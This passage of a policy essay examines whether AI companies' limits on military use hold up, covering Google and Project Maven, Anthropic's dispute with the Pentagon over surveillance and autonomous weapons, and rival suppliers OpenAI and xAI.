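ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) similarly attributes the limits of the UN's nuclear resolution to rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. Critics can still quote a declaration that states ignore. Officials who have promised responsible human control may find it harder to explain a 20-second review if someone can prove it took place.

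### Anthropic, the Pentagon and rival suppliers

Companies can restrict military AI without a treaty by refusing to sell it for certain uses. These refusals test the substitution explanation on a small scale, with other suppliers as the substitutes. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested the company's work on Project Maven. Google changed its policy in response and let the contract lapse, but the Pentagon continued the project with other companies, including Palantir.

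Anthropic supplied Claude for classified work but would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes and set a deadline of 27 February 2026. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei refused to drop the two limits. He argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though he thought such weapons might eventually be important for national defence.

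President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain, a label that can keep other military contractors from using its products. That spring, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures, while an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate order against the company.

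OpenAI, a rival, announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline and said it had kept similar limits. But the contract language it published in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) allowed all lawful uses and barred its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon can rewrite its policy, so this limit is weaker than one a supplier controls. OpenAI also said it would run its models only in the cloud, which would make them harder to put inside a weapon. Elon Musk's company xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's general terms.

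Rival suppliers therefore did much to defeat Anthropic's limits, though not immediately. Trump gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase out Claude, which suggests officials did not think they could replace it right away. The war on Iran began the day after Anthropic's deadline, with Claude reportedly still running in Maven. A company with the best model may have bargaining power for a few months, but it loses much of it once a competitor's model is good enough.

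The dispute also barely concerned target recommendation. Anthropic objected to weapons that select and attack targets without a person, while Maven formally leaves the decision to an officer. If the Pentagon had accepted both of Anthropic's conditions, it could still have used Claude to help rank the targets in Iran. Even the supplier most willing to lose business over military AI did not try to ban the use that armies would find hardest to replace.

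If Congress required a minimum review of each target or prohibited fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon could not escape the rule by changing suppliers, as it could with a limit set by one company. But Congress would have to decide whether American forces should accept the limit when China's and Russia's might not, the same problem treaty negotiators face.
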